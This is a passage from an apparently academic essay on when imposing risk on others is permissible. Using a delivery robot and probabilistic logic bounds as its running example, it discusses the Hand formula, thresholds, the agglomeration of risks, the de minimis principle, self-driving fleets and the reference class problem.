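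The fast crossing has a 0.002 probability of injury whatever the robot is carrying, but it is justified when the robot is delivering blood and not when it is delivering lunch. No function of that probability alone, whether a threshold or something more complex, can distinguish the two errands. A rule that also includes the cost of delay can. If an injury is assigned a cost of 1,000,000, the detour has the lowest expected cost when a minute of delay costs less than about 22, the fast crossing does when a minute costs more than 750, and the slow crossing does in between. An engineer could turn these ranges into a separate threshold for each type of errand, an approach discussed below.

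The weakest version of reduction treats the bound only as a ceiling, and it is also tenable if the ceiling is high enough. A ceiling of 0.002 allows the fast crossing for blood and leaves the route for lunch to be chosen on other grounds. Safety regulators use ceilings in roughly this way. The original bound of 0.001 fails even as a ceiling, because it forbids the fast crossing for blood.

A lawyer might object to counting the patient's loss as a cost of slowing down, because in Pandya's version of the formula a precaution's cost is what the defendant pays for it. Perry (2024) finds that courts have hardly ever considered the harm that precautions do to third parties. For example, a news site that withholds unconfirmed details about an alleged swindler is less likely to defame an innocent person, but more people may be swindled if the allegation is true. If a court ignored the patient and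 valued the robot's time at 2.5 a minute on both errands, the formula would require the detour for blood as well. Hardly anyone would accept that, which is surely a reason to count the patient's loss.

### The case for a threshold

Lord Reid's opinion in *Bolton v Stone* offers some support for a threshold. He said that a careful person tries not to create a "substantial" risk, and that a reasonable person would disregard a risk only if it was extremely small. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, reads him as rejecting balancing in favour of a simpler test. Under that test, anyone who creates a substantial, foreseeable risk is negligent, however difficult the precautions would have been, but small risks may be ignored.

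In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, Lord Reid modified his position. People may ignore far-fetched risks, must weigh small but real ones against the difficulty of removing them, and, on Gilles's reading, must not create substantial ones at all. This sets two thresholds with balancing between them, and has the advantage of limiting the risk anyone may impose on a pedestrian for convenience.

English judges did not adopt the upper threshold. In the fifteen years between the two cases, the House of Lords balanced risks against precautions on at least six occasions, and Lord Reid joined in each time. Gilles has found no later English judge who relied on *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* to treat substantial risks more strictly. But he also points out that judges weigh the factors by impression, and that a judgment for the injured person can be almost identical to one for the other side, apart from a few adjectives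 and the conclusion. With a numerical threshold, the robot's operator would at least know in advance which crossings were lawful.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm violates someone's rights. He also considered a sliding limit, under which the probability cutoff falls as the harm gets worse, so that an act violates a person's rights once its expected harm to that person reaches a set value. This handles bruises and deaths better than a fixed probability does, but somebody still has to choose the value, and his point that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights counts against any value above zero. The sliding limit also treats a fast crossing on a lunch errand the same as one on a blood errand, because the expected harm to a pedestrian is the same.

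The philosopher James Lenman contrasts a drive in the country with setting off explosions in a kitchen. Both can be done purely for pleasure and put other people at some risk, yet most people would accept the drive and object to the explosions. The obvious explanation is that the drive is much safer. If so, some risks are low enough that a trivial reason is enough to justify them, as a threshold implies. The contrast supports a threshold less well if a careful hobbyist makes the explosions exactly as safe for the neighbours as the drive. Some people would still object, perhaps because the neighbours also go for drives but do not blow things up.

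*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) explains Rahul Kumar's view that a drunk driver wrongs even the pedestrians he misses, because they are entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within acceptable limits. This describes well what people expect on the road. But the limit has to be one the pedestrian could reasonably agree to, and what people could reasonably agree to depends on what the activity is for. A limit set for a lunch delivery would therefore not automatically apply to an ambulance.

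### Reasonable or merely rational?

The argument from lunch and blood used the Hand formula, which has serious critics. Gregory Keating's *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory* (1996) builds on a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rational people pursue their own ends efficiently, while reasonable people also limit that pursuit on terms that others can accept. Someone who will bear both the burden of a precaution and the risk of injury can rationally weigh one against the other. But when one person saves time and another may lose a leg, Keating thinks that the terms have to be fair to both, and that freedom from serious injury deserves more protection than its monetary value would suggest.

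Suppose a customer's time is worth 30 a minute. The slow crossing for this customer has a total expected cost of 860, against 1,000 for the detour, so the Hand formula now permits the slow crossing. Pedestrians then face five times the risk they would face from the detour because the customer is well paid. A rational planner who cared only about the total would accept this, but pedestrians would be unlikely to accept the customer's pay as a reason for the added risk.

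One response is to require a precaution unless its cost is *disproportionate* to the risk, which Gilles considers the best single description of balancing in English law. If the rule tripled the weight of expected harm, the detour would be required again, since it would prevent 1,200 in weighted harm at a cost of 540 in delay. The extra weight protects pedestrians better, but it doesn't fully answer Keating, because the result still depends on probabilities and costs, and a high enough price for the customer's time would still justify the slow crossing.

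*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* proposes a different repair. It first compares the burden on the person who would bear the most from the precaution with the expected loss of the person who would face the most without it. It considers total burdens and losses only if these individual stakes are roughly equal. The article applies this test to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel system could explode. Ford argued that a safety feature costing $11 a car would cost $137 million in total and prevent only $49.5 million in losses, but the jury still found the company negligent. The article explains the verdict by the disparity between $11 for a buyer and a fatal fire for a victim.

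Ford's figures do not quite support that explanation. They imply about 12.5 million vehicles and an average expected loss of about $4 per vehicle, which is less than $11. Comparing individuals therefore favours the safety feature only if some people faced well above the average risk, or if the jury compared $11 with the death itself and ignored its probability. In the blood delivery case, comparing individuals makes no difference. Even if a single pedestrian bore the whole risk, slowing down would reduce that person's expected loss by 1,500 and raise the patient's by 10,000.

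Some harms may need separate treatment because nothing can make up for them. Hayenhjelm (2018), in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, explores the idea that it is wrong to risk a harm that is in principle irreparable, such as the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing. This idea counts against using one threshold for every harm, but an engineer could accommodate it by giving irreparable harms their own label and a much stricter bound.

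### Consent

An engineer can test whether a factor matters independently of the probabilities and costs by changing only that factor. If the verdict changes, no formula that uses only probabilities and costs can be correct.

Consent can change whether a risk is acceptable even when its probability stays the same. A robot could cross either of two identical footpaths fast, with a 0.002 probability of injuring someone. One path is in a public park, and the other is on a test track where informed, well-paid volunteers have agreed to walk in front of the robot. Many people would accept the trial on the track but object to the one in the park, though every number in the model is the same. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* proposes a similar distinction in law, keeping the Hand formula for harm between parties to a voluntary transaction and replacing it for harm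 to third parties.

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being tested on their streets and threw rocks at them. One resident, whose ten-year-old son had almost been hit, did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". His wife, whom Maheshwari and Nyholm quote, objected to the lack of consent, saying, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". Lowering the cars' accident rate would have at least partly addressed his concern about safety, but not her objection that they had never been asked.

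An engineer can add a label for consent and bound only the injuries of people who have not agreed to the risk:

`P≤0.001 [F (injury ∧ ¬consented)]`

Requiring individual consent works on the test track, where the volunteers have signed a form. In the park, nobody can ask every passer-by, and if each had a veto, a single refusal would keep the robot at the kerb. Some risks therefore have to be permissible without individual consent, and the formula does not help identify which ones.

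### Reciprocity and the right against exposure

Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a defeasible right not to be exposed to risks by other people's actions, meaning a right that sufficiently good reasons can override. It can be overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but most people benefit from a system in which everyone may drive under the same rules. Because the right applies at every level of risk, the robot's operator has to justify even the detour, with its probability of 0.0001. A threshold view requires no justification for risks below the threshold.

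In Steigleder's account, people have a similar right not to be exposed to relevant harms without sufficient reasons, but they also have a limited right to act in ways that put others at risk. He distinguishes risks that can't be generally prohibited without restricting agents' freedom too much from risks that can't be generally permitted without doing too much damage to the well-being of those exposed. The boundary depends on what people would lose under each general rule, so the probability of harm alone does not determine it.

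Suppose the robot serves a neighbourhood whose residents all order from it and all walk along the footpath. Now suppose the pedestrians are the same but the customers live in a richer district across town. The probability of injury and the total cost stay the same, but the pedestrians no longer get anything in return for the danger, so on Hansson's view the justification fails. On that view, no function of only the trip's injury probability and total cost can determine whether the risk is justified. A function of probabilities could still do so if a modeller recorded each person's risks and benefits separately and compared them.

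*The Domain of Torts* describes a version of this idea in existing law. When the benefit of an activity is purely private, someone who exposes a victim to a nonreciprocal risk has to pay for the harm, however large the benefit. When the benefit is public, courts use the Hand formula. On this account, the operator of a lunch service would have to compensate an injured pedestrian even if the robot had taken the detour. But a duty to pay for an injury is different from a ban on running the risk, so this is only indirect evidence about which trips are permissible.

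### Unchecked power

Equal exposure to a risk does not always make it acceptable to impose. Two drunk drivers who speed towards each other impose the same risk on one another, but Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that each still wrongs the other. They explain this through domination, which in republican political philosophy means being subject to power that someone can exercise at will and with impunity. The standard example is an enslaved person with a kind master. The master may be very unlikely to interfere, but republicans hold that the enslaved person is unfree because he could do so whenever he liked.

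Maheshwari and Nyholm apply the idea of dominating risk imposition to office cleaners in San Francisco who complained in March 2020 that they had been sent, without warning, into offices used by people infected with the coronavirus. The company had carefully informed and protected its technical and financial staff. The cleaners depended on their employers for both income and safety, and could not easily refuse or leave. Maheshwari and Nyholm do not think all risk imposition is dominating. A swimming coach exposes pupils to some danger, but a pupil can usually find another coach without much difficulty.

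PCTL's treatment of MDPs comes close to part of this account. Under the kind master's actual policy, the probability of interference is close to zero. Its maximum over all his policies is 1, and an upper bound checked on the full MDP uses the maximum. PCTL can therefore distinguish what a powerful party is likely to do from what it could do. But if one operator answers to an elected council, which can fine it and withdraw its licence, and another answers to nobody, both may still be able to choose the same routes and both may in fact cross slowly. The actual and maximum probabilities of injury are then the same for both operators, and so are the costs of each route, but only the second has unchecked power over the people on the footpath. Domination is therefore not a function of these probabilities, and no threshold the engineer chooses can detect it.

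Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that establishing a dominating relationship is likely to make a risk imposition impermissible whatever its benefits. This seems too strong for the blood delivery. If the only available robot belonged to an unaccountable operator, there would be good reason to regulate the operator, but its lack of accountability would be a poor reason to withhold the blood. Accountability also doesn't make every crossing acceptable, since a council could approve a reckless one. The pedestrians need both a limit on the probability of injury and some control over the people who set it.

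## Adding up risks over acts, people and time

So far the footpath model has covered a single trip. A slow crossing has a 0.0005 probability of injury, which is within the bound of 0.001. If the model covers a morning trip and an evening trip, the probability of at least one injury is 1 − 0.9995² = 0.00099975, which is still within the bound. A third trip raises it to about 0.0015, which exceeds the bound, even though the robot crosses the same way each time. Whether the robot complies therefore depends on how many trips the modeller counts as one piece of conduct.

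This is awkward even for the ceiling version of reduction, because a ceiling on the risk of each trip does not keep the combined risk of a day's trips under the same ceiling.

### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

Philosophers came to this problem through moral absolutism, the view that some kinds of act are wrong however much good they would do. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Since courts are never completely certain of guilt, an absolutist has to say what to do when an act only might be of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three options:

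- Forbid the act if there is any chance at all that it is of that kind. Like the robot's threshold of zero, this rules out almost everything, since any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten.
- Forbid the act only if it is certain to be of that kind. The rule then hardly ever applies.
- Set a threshold t. Above t, no benefit can justify the act, but below t a large enough benefit can.

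The threshold option is the same as the ceiling version of reduction. Suppose acts A and B each carry a risk slightly below the threshold t, and each does enough good to be permissible whether or not the agent does the other. Doing both carries a risk above t, so the pair is forbidden. This is the agglomeration problem. Huemer objects that forbidding the pair violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong".

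The principle applies only when each act is right whether or not the other is done. A bomb-disposal officer might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. This isn't a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone. Acts A and B don't interfere with each other in this way.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) is the source of the case that later writers argue about. (Michael Smith is not the Smith of the revolver case.) Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman ought to kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is a danger through no fault of his own, and he can't tell which kind each skier is. Each skier is innocent with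 probability p, independently of the other, so the probability that at least one is innocent is 2p − p².

If p is 0.08 and t is 0.1, the marksman may shoot either skier, but shooting both carries a risk of 0.1536. A defender of thresholds could reply that each shot should be judged separately. But suppose the marksman can kill both skiers with one bullet. That is a single act, and its risk exceeds the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* finds it implausible that he may kill both with two bullets but not with one.

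### Pooling the risks, or keeping them apart

One reply is that earlier risks use up part of an allowance, so the marksman may not fire the second shot once he has fired the first. Huemer tests this on criminal courts. Suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of t, which seems more than cautious. Over millions of trials, they will still almost certainly punish an innocent person, so the allowance rules out the whole system. If all juries share one allowance, every conviction raises the standard of proof for the next trial. If each jury has its own allowance, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty next time, while a new jury would need only 95%.

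A lifetime allowance of 0.001 would let the robot make two slow crossings or ten detours. Its operator could then replace it with an identical robot whose allowance was unused, and the pedestrians would be no safer.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed keeping the risks to different people separate. They hold that constraints protect individuals, so the threshold t applies to each person's own risk of having their rights violated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means the marksman may shoot both skiers, because neither skier's probability of being an innocent victim exceeds t. The view also allows courts to keep punishing people, since each defendant's own risk of wrongful punishment stays low however many trials there are.

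It fails when several risks fall on the same person. Huemer allows that such cases are less common and may seem less troubling, but they are normal for a delivery robot with a fixed route. Suppose fifty people are on the footpath during each slow crossing and share the risk equally, so each has a 0.00001 probability of injury. Someone who is there for a hundred crossings is still just within a limit of 0.001. The next crossing takes that person over the limit, while a tourist beside them is still far below it.

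### Where a threshold might come from

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to use stochastic dominance to derive a threshold instead of stipulating one. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Each has an even chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2.

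In his main example, someone has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise ranks above any enjoyment, and breaking one ranks below everything else. Without a promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If the probability of a promise is q, painting is worth at least 20 with probability q, and the game is with probability 1 − q. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every other level, so it dominates exactly when q is at least 0.5.

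This explains why the threshold is 0.5 and not 0.51, while most defenders of thresholds can't justify their exact number. But nobody would let a robot cross with a 0.49 probability of injuring someone. Tarsney sees the same difficulty for a judge who has a 0.49 chance of punishing an innocent person, and treats his result as a minimum standard that other principles might tighten. The derivation also works only if a kept promise counts as supremely good. If it were neutral, painting would not dominate at 0.5.

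For pairs of acts, Tarsney proposes a principle called Minimalism, on which the threshold applies only to simple choices and the status of a sequence follows from the status of its parts. A marksman who could shoot each skier separately faces two choices, even if he kills both with one bullet. If he can only shoot both at once, he faces one choice, and the threshold forbids the shot. So he may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them one at a time. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse for an absolutist.

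He supports that judgement with a series of cases. An agent takes a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, and does so a thousand times with different people. The probability of killing at least one innocent person is then about 0.99996. If she may press a thousand buttons separately, it is hard to see why she may not press a master button that does the same thing. Minimalism rules out pressing the master button only when she has no separate buttons. An operator who has to update a thousand robots all at once is in that position. If the update makes each robot cross slowly once, the probability that at least one injures somebody is about 39%.

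### A proof, and two ways around it

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that the trouble is not peculiar to skiers. He considers rules that judge an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it with the alternatives. He asks such a rule to meet four conditions:

1. It gives a verdict on every act.
2. It permits some acts that might violate a constraint.
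3. It absolutely forbids some acts that are not certain to violate one.
4. It gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts in morally equivalent situations.

No rule of this type can meet all four conditions. A sequence of permitted risks can add up to the same prospect as a forbidden act, so the verdict depends on whether someone describes the conduct as one act or many. The proof covers fixed limits on expected harm as well as on probability, so it also applies to a probability limit that falls as the harm gets worse.

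A defender can insist that one level of description is right. An engineer could stipulate that the unit is one trip. That is workable, but the norm "do not impose unreasonable risk on others" doesn't mention trips, so the engineer has added something to it.

Lee-Stronach finds two kinds of rule that do satisfy the conditions. The first is a lexicographic rule, which minimises expected wrongdoing and uses other benefits only to break ties. Under this rule, the robot would take the detour even when carrying blood for a patient, because no benefit to the patient could outweigh the smallest extra risk of wrongfully injuring a pedestrian.

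The other kind of rule caps how much good can count against a constraint. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives can justify a certain killing, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. Suppose two rescues would each be worth 95 alone, and each carries an 8% risk of killing a different innocent person. Either is permissible alone, because 95 outweighs the risk's expected value of −80. Together the rescues are worth at most 100 and the risks −160, so the second rescue is wrong once the agent has carried out the first. This respects Huemer's principle, because each rescue is right only if the agent does not do the other. The drawback is that the second group's lives count for very little only because the agent has already saved the first group.

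Neither rule is a probability bound, and neither is Huemer's own solution, which gives every reason a finite weight and multiplies it by the probability that the reason applies. Such weights can be added across acts. In the Hand formula, for example, the expected harm that the detour prevents and the burden of its delay are both a hundred times as large for a hundred lunch trips as for one. The verdict is therefore the same, and nobody has to decide how many acts the robot has performed.

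### The same gap in the logic

PCTL reproduces the agglomeration problem exactly. Suppose that the robot satisfies a separate bound for each of two harms:

`P≤p [F burn] ∧ P≤p [F collision]`

The strongest conclusion that always follows is

`P≤2p [F (burn ∨ collision)]`

The probability of at least one of two harms is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability of both. If each harm has probability p, the probability of at least one is p when they always occur together, 2p when they never do, and 2p − p² when they are independent, as with the skiers. If a thousand harms each have a probability of at most 0.001, these bounds guarantee only that the probability of at least one is no more than 1, which is true of any event.

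The gap closes when p is zero. If neither harm can ever have a positive probability, the same is true of "either harm", so absolute bans combine in a way that positive thresholds do not. Adding the "ought" operator doesn't close the gap for positive thresholds. A robot that ought to satisfy each of the two bounds ought to satisfy both, but satisfying both still allows the probability of "either harm" to be as high as 2p.

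An engineer who wants 0.001 to cover both harms can write `P≤0.001 [F (burn ∨ collision)]` or give each harm a bound of 0.0005. The logic can express either policy, but it does not determine which harms belong under one bound.

### The longer the robot works

Time causes the same difficulty. In the original model, "delivered" was a final state. If the robot instead goes back to the kerb after every delivery, the equation for the slow crossing becomes

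x(kerb) = 0.0005 + 0.9995 × x(kerb),

whose only solution is 1. The robot will injure someone sooner or later with probability 1. More generally, if the hazard is a constant h on every trip, the probability of at least one injury within k trips is 1 − (1 − h)^k, which tends to 1 as k grows.

| Trips | Cross slowly (h = 0.0005) | Take the detour (h = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
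| 1,000 | 39.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 63.2% |

`P≤0.001 [F injury]` is therefore false of any robot that keeps working indefinitely with a hazard per trip that never falls below some fixed positive number. Making the robot a thousand times safer postpones the injury but leaves the formula false. To satisfy it, the robot has to eventually stop working or become safer so quickly that its total risk stays small. Even if the robot made only 10,000 trips, the hazard per trip would have to be at most about one in ten million, a thousandth of the hazard on the detour.

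The norm restricts long careers much less. A bus driver who works for forty years is more likely to injure someone than one who resigns after a week, but it isn't unreasonable for a careful driver to keep working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly calls a fixed limit on the probability of *ever* harming an innocent person unworkable, because any large criminal justice system will eventually imprison one.

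The obvious fix is to add a horizon, as in `P≤0.05 [F≤100 injury]`. If one step of the model is one trip, the slow crossing passes, with a 4.9% probability of injury over 100 trips. Over 1,000 trips the probability far exceeds the threshold, so the choice of horizon matters as much as the choice of threshold. The horizon is also measured in model steps, so if a modeller divides each trip into ten steps, the same formula covers only ten trips instead of a hundred.

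Finite horizons also create loopholes. If a 100-step risk bound has to hold only from the start, an optimiser can postpone dangerous manoeuvres until step 101. Imposing a new limit each month closes that loophole but still lets the total risk rise. If a robot has a 0.1% risk each month and the months are independent, its risk over 100 months is 9.5%.

### Risks too small to count

According to the *de minimis* principle, some risks are so small that nobody needs to add them up. A lifetime risk of one in a million is a common candidate for the cutoff. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no cutoff belongs in a theory of how people should choose. They start from Martin Peterson, who had asked why anyone should ignore a risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. He answered that the limit is vague, though a risk of 10⁻¹² is clearly below it.

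Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that this depends on how many people are exposed. In a population of 10²⁰, a 10⁻¹² risk of death for each person would kill a hundred million people on average. The cutoff therefore has to vary with the context, and someone has to decide how large the context is.

They argue that both possible answers fail. Suppose that a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, and that a thousand towns of 10,000 people each decide whether to allow it. In any one town, the chance of any death is about 1%, which the council may call negligible. If every council does so, ten people die on average, and the chance that at least one dies is above 99.99%. Councils that apply the principle locally therefore ignore a practically certain death. To apply it globally, a regulator would have to consider everyone who will ever be exposed, along with the other chemicals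 that people are likely to introduce. No ordinary decision-maker can do this, and one who could would have little need for the principle as a shortcut.

Terje Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. A regulator with limited staff has to leave some risks uninvestigated. But the sensible reason to leave one alone is that investigating it would cost more than it is likely to save, and that depends on how many people face the risk, which a fixed probability does not reflect.

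Ignoring small probabilities also gives modellers a reason to divide outcomes finely. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) describes two commanders who want to test identical missiles and who ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of hitting a building with 100 civilians inside, so he may not fire. Doris's missile has a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 civilians and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101. She ignores both possibilities and fires, although her missile is just as likely as Boris's to hit a building. In PCTL, a bound of 0.003 on a single label "civilians killed" forbids both tests, while separate bounds of 0.003 on "99 killed" and "101 killed" permit Doris's.

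Martin Smith, whose revolver case appeared earlier, has proposed ignoring possibilities that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson raise three objections in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. A Markov chain contains probabilities but doesn't rank events by how abnormal they are, so an engineer who preferred Smith's version would have to add that ranking.

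### One driver or a whole fleet

Few human drivers face the same dangerous decision more than once or twice, so the choice between counting one act and counting many may seem to matter little for them. It matters more for the designer of a self-driving car, who makes that decision for every car at once. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the resulting difficulty the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent acts on somebody's behalf, but it is often unclear whether that is a low-level agent, such as the car's user, or a high-level agent, such as the designer or a regulator.

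Thoma's example is a car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks that many drivers would still stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this risk aversion is neither irrational nor immoral. If the car acts on its user's behalf, its designers should allow for such attitudes, perhaps with a setting the user can adjust.

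The designer, who controls all the cars, sees the choice differently. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Staying in lane has less than a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250, and changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Staying in lane, the cautious-looking option, is therefore almost certain to kill more people. Thoma concludes that a proxy for the designer should be risk-neutral, meaning it should minimise the average number of deaths.

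Both framings have drawbacks. Designing for the user means accepting a worse total outcome, while designing for the fleet gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Designing for the fleet may also leave a user with the memory of a crash that she would have steered to avoid. Thoma doubts the popular view that designers and users can simply share responsibility, because each could be held responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

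The fleet argument depends heavily on the outcomes of the lane changes being independent. If one hidden software fault made them all succeed or fail together, repeating the choice would not average out the risk. The fleet would face a single large gamble, and a designer would again have some reason to be cautious.

A bound on the probability that someone is killed works poorly both for a single case and for 100,000 cases. For a single case, any threshold from 0.001 up to, but not including, 0.003 requires the lane change, whatever the user thinks about killing two people. Over 100,000 cases, both policies are so likely to kill somebody that no useful threshold separates them. The engineer can do better by adding a counter to the model and bounding the probability of more than 250 deaths. A limit of 1% then allows the lane change and rules out staying in lane.

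### One vendor or a crowd

Suppose the robot can take either of two slow routes, each with a 0.0005 probability of injuring someone per trip. The first passes a different crowd of a thousand people every time, with the risk spread evenly among them. The second passes only a single street vendor, who bears all the risk. `P≤0.001 [F injury]` holds for one trip on either route. After a thousand trips, the probability that someone has been injured is about 39% on both routes, but each passer-by on the first has had a one-in-two-million chance of injury, and the vendor has had a 39% chance.

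The formula cannot capture the difference because the label "injury" does not record who was hurt. An engineer can add a label for each person and require `P≤0.001 [F injuredᵢ]` for every person i. This formalizes the approach of Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, and it protects the vendor.

Huemer gives a case against relying on these individual limits alone. A soldier in a just war can end it in three ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent inhabitants.

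| Tactic | Highest risk to one innocent person | Probability that any innocent person dies | Average number of innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

With an individual limit of 10%, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother. A limit of 10% on the probability that *anyone* innocent dies correctly rules out destroying the city, but shooting the brother still ranks below the building. Only the average number of deaths puts the tactics in the order that almost everybody would choose.

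The average, however, doesn't reflect how risk is distributed among people. Thoma points out that if one of two people has to suffer the same harm, choosing the victim outright and tossing a fair coin have the same expected value, though the coin seems fairer. Similarly, if the robot divided its thousand trips equally among ten street corners, each with its own vendor, each vendor's chance of injury would be 4.9% instead of 39%, but the average number of injuries and the probability that someone gets hurt would be the same.

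## Whose probabilities the model contains

So far, the robot's injury probabilities have been stipulations. Moral philosophers often stipulate probabilities too. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, notes that Lenman simply assigns a one-in-a-million risk of death to his country drive and a one-in-ten risk to the kitchen explosions. An engineer checking a real robot needs a source for the numbers. If one model gives the slow crossing an injury probability of 0.0005 and another gives it 0.0015, only the first satisfies the bound of 0.001, and the logic provides no basis for choosing between the models.

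### Four places to get a number

Suppose the footpath runs past a school, and somebody has to decide whether the slow crossing meets the bound.

| Source of the probability | Injury per slow crossing | Bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own estimate | 0.0003 | holds |
| The designer's simulation | 0.0005 | holds |
| Long-run frequency | 0.0002 on all footpaths, 0.004 beside schools | depends on the group |
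| What a careful engineer would believe on the available evidence | about 0.0015 | fails |

The robot's estimate is low because its camera cannot see behind parked vans and the designer's simulation contained only adults. The accident frequencies are facts about the world, but nobody has compiled the records. A careful engineer would have noticed the school on a map, read the complaints from parents and raised the estimate.

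The legal philosopher John Oberdiek rejects both extremes in his book *Imposing Risk* (2017), which Simons reviewed for the online law journal Jotwell. Oberdiek calls purely subjective accounts, which use the agent's own beliefs, "suitably practical but insufficiently normative". They cannot explain what is wrong with someone who ignores evidence of a high risk and sincerely believes that the risk is low. On such an account, the robot with the blocked view complies. The designer's model has the same weakness because it also consists of beliefs, in this case the designer's.

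Purely objective accounts, which use relative frequencies, have the opposite fault. Burri imagines a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and 365 serious accidents result. For a frequentist, an hour's walk there has a one-in-a-million probability of causing serious harm, even if nobody ever collected the figures. Without them, a dog owner can hardly follow a rule based on that probability.

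Oberdiek therefore prefers an evidence-relative probability, based on what a reasonable person would believe after taking reasonable care to investigate. Negligence law similarly holds people to what they knew or should have known. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the Privy Council considered what a competent ship's engineer would have known about burning oil. Burri defines the probability more exactly, as the degree of belief that a conscientious and statistically well-versed reasoner would have given the evidence. This standard seems the best of the four for a risk-imposition norm, although a court has to reconstruct the belief after the harm, when hindsight can distort it. The standard also assumes that the careful reasoner would arrive at a number.

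### Which group does the crossing belong to?

The table contains two frequencies for one crossing because the crossing belongs to two reference classes. A reference class is a group of cases whose frequency of harm is used to estimate the probability of harm in one of them, and every case belongs to many such classes. Simons gives the example of someone who is an American male, an Indiana-born actor and a regular smoker. His estimated probability of dying in a car crash may be different for each class.

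The reference class problem is usually associated with frequencies, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it. Switching from frequencies to a careful person's beliefs therefore doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations ought to constrain those beliefs.

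An old piece of advice is to use the narrowest class with reliable data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a puzzle in which that advice gives no answer. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 0.99 if he counts as a spectator, 0.1 if he counts as a scout and about 0.33 if he counts as a Canadian, and there are no data on other Canadian scouts. (The figures actually settle his case. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, so one of the ten must belong to both groups, and only Alfred does. With eleven payers in total, the puzzle works.)

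Oberdiek answers that people should give a risk its "gravest characterization", so that they can justify it to those who bear it. A mine owner has to consider the risk to miners, not the lower risk to everyone in coal country. For the robot, this favours the school figure of 0.004. Simons asks how far to narrow the group. Should the mine owner consider the risk to inattentive miners, or to miners who were already ill? Likewise, the engineer could narrow the case from footpaths beside schools to those footpaths at home time, and then to home time in the rain.

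Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for large numbers of cases. Suppose two models of the robot's crossings have passed every test so far, but for a certain 5,000 crossings one puts the injury probability at 0.0002 and the other at 0.004, so the first predicts one injury and the second predicts twenty. Those crossings form a reference class, and the outcome will count against at least one of the models, which its makers can then correct. Two well-tested models therefore cannot go on disagreeing widely about a large share of cases. This is a real advance for a company with a lot of data, but it doesn't settle the probability for one particular crossing, and in this example the evidence consists of injuries.

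### Walking the pit bull

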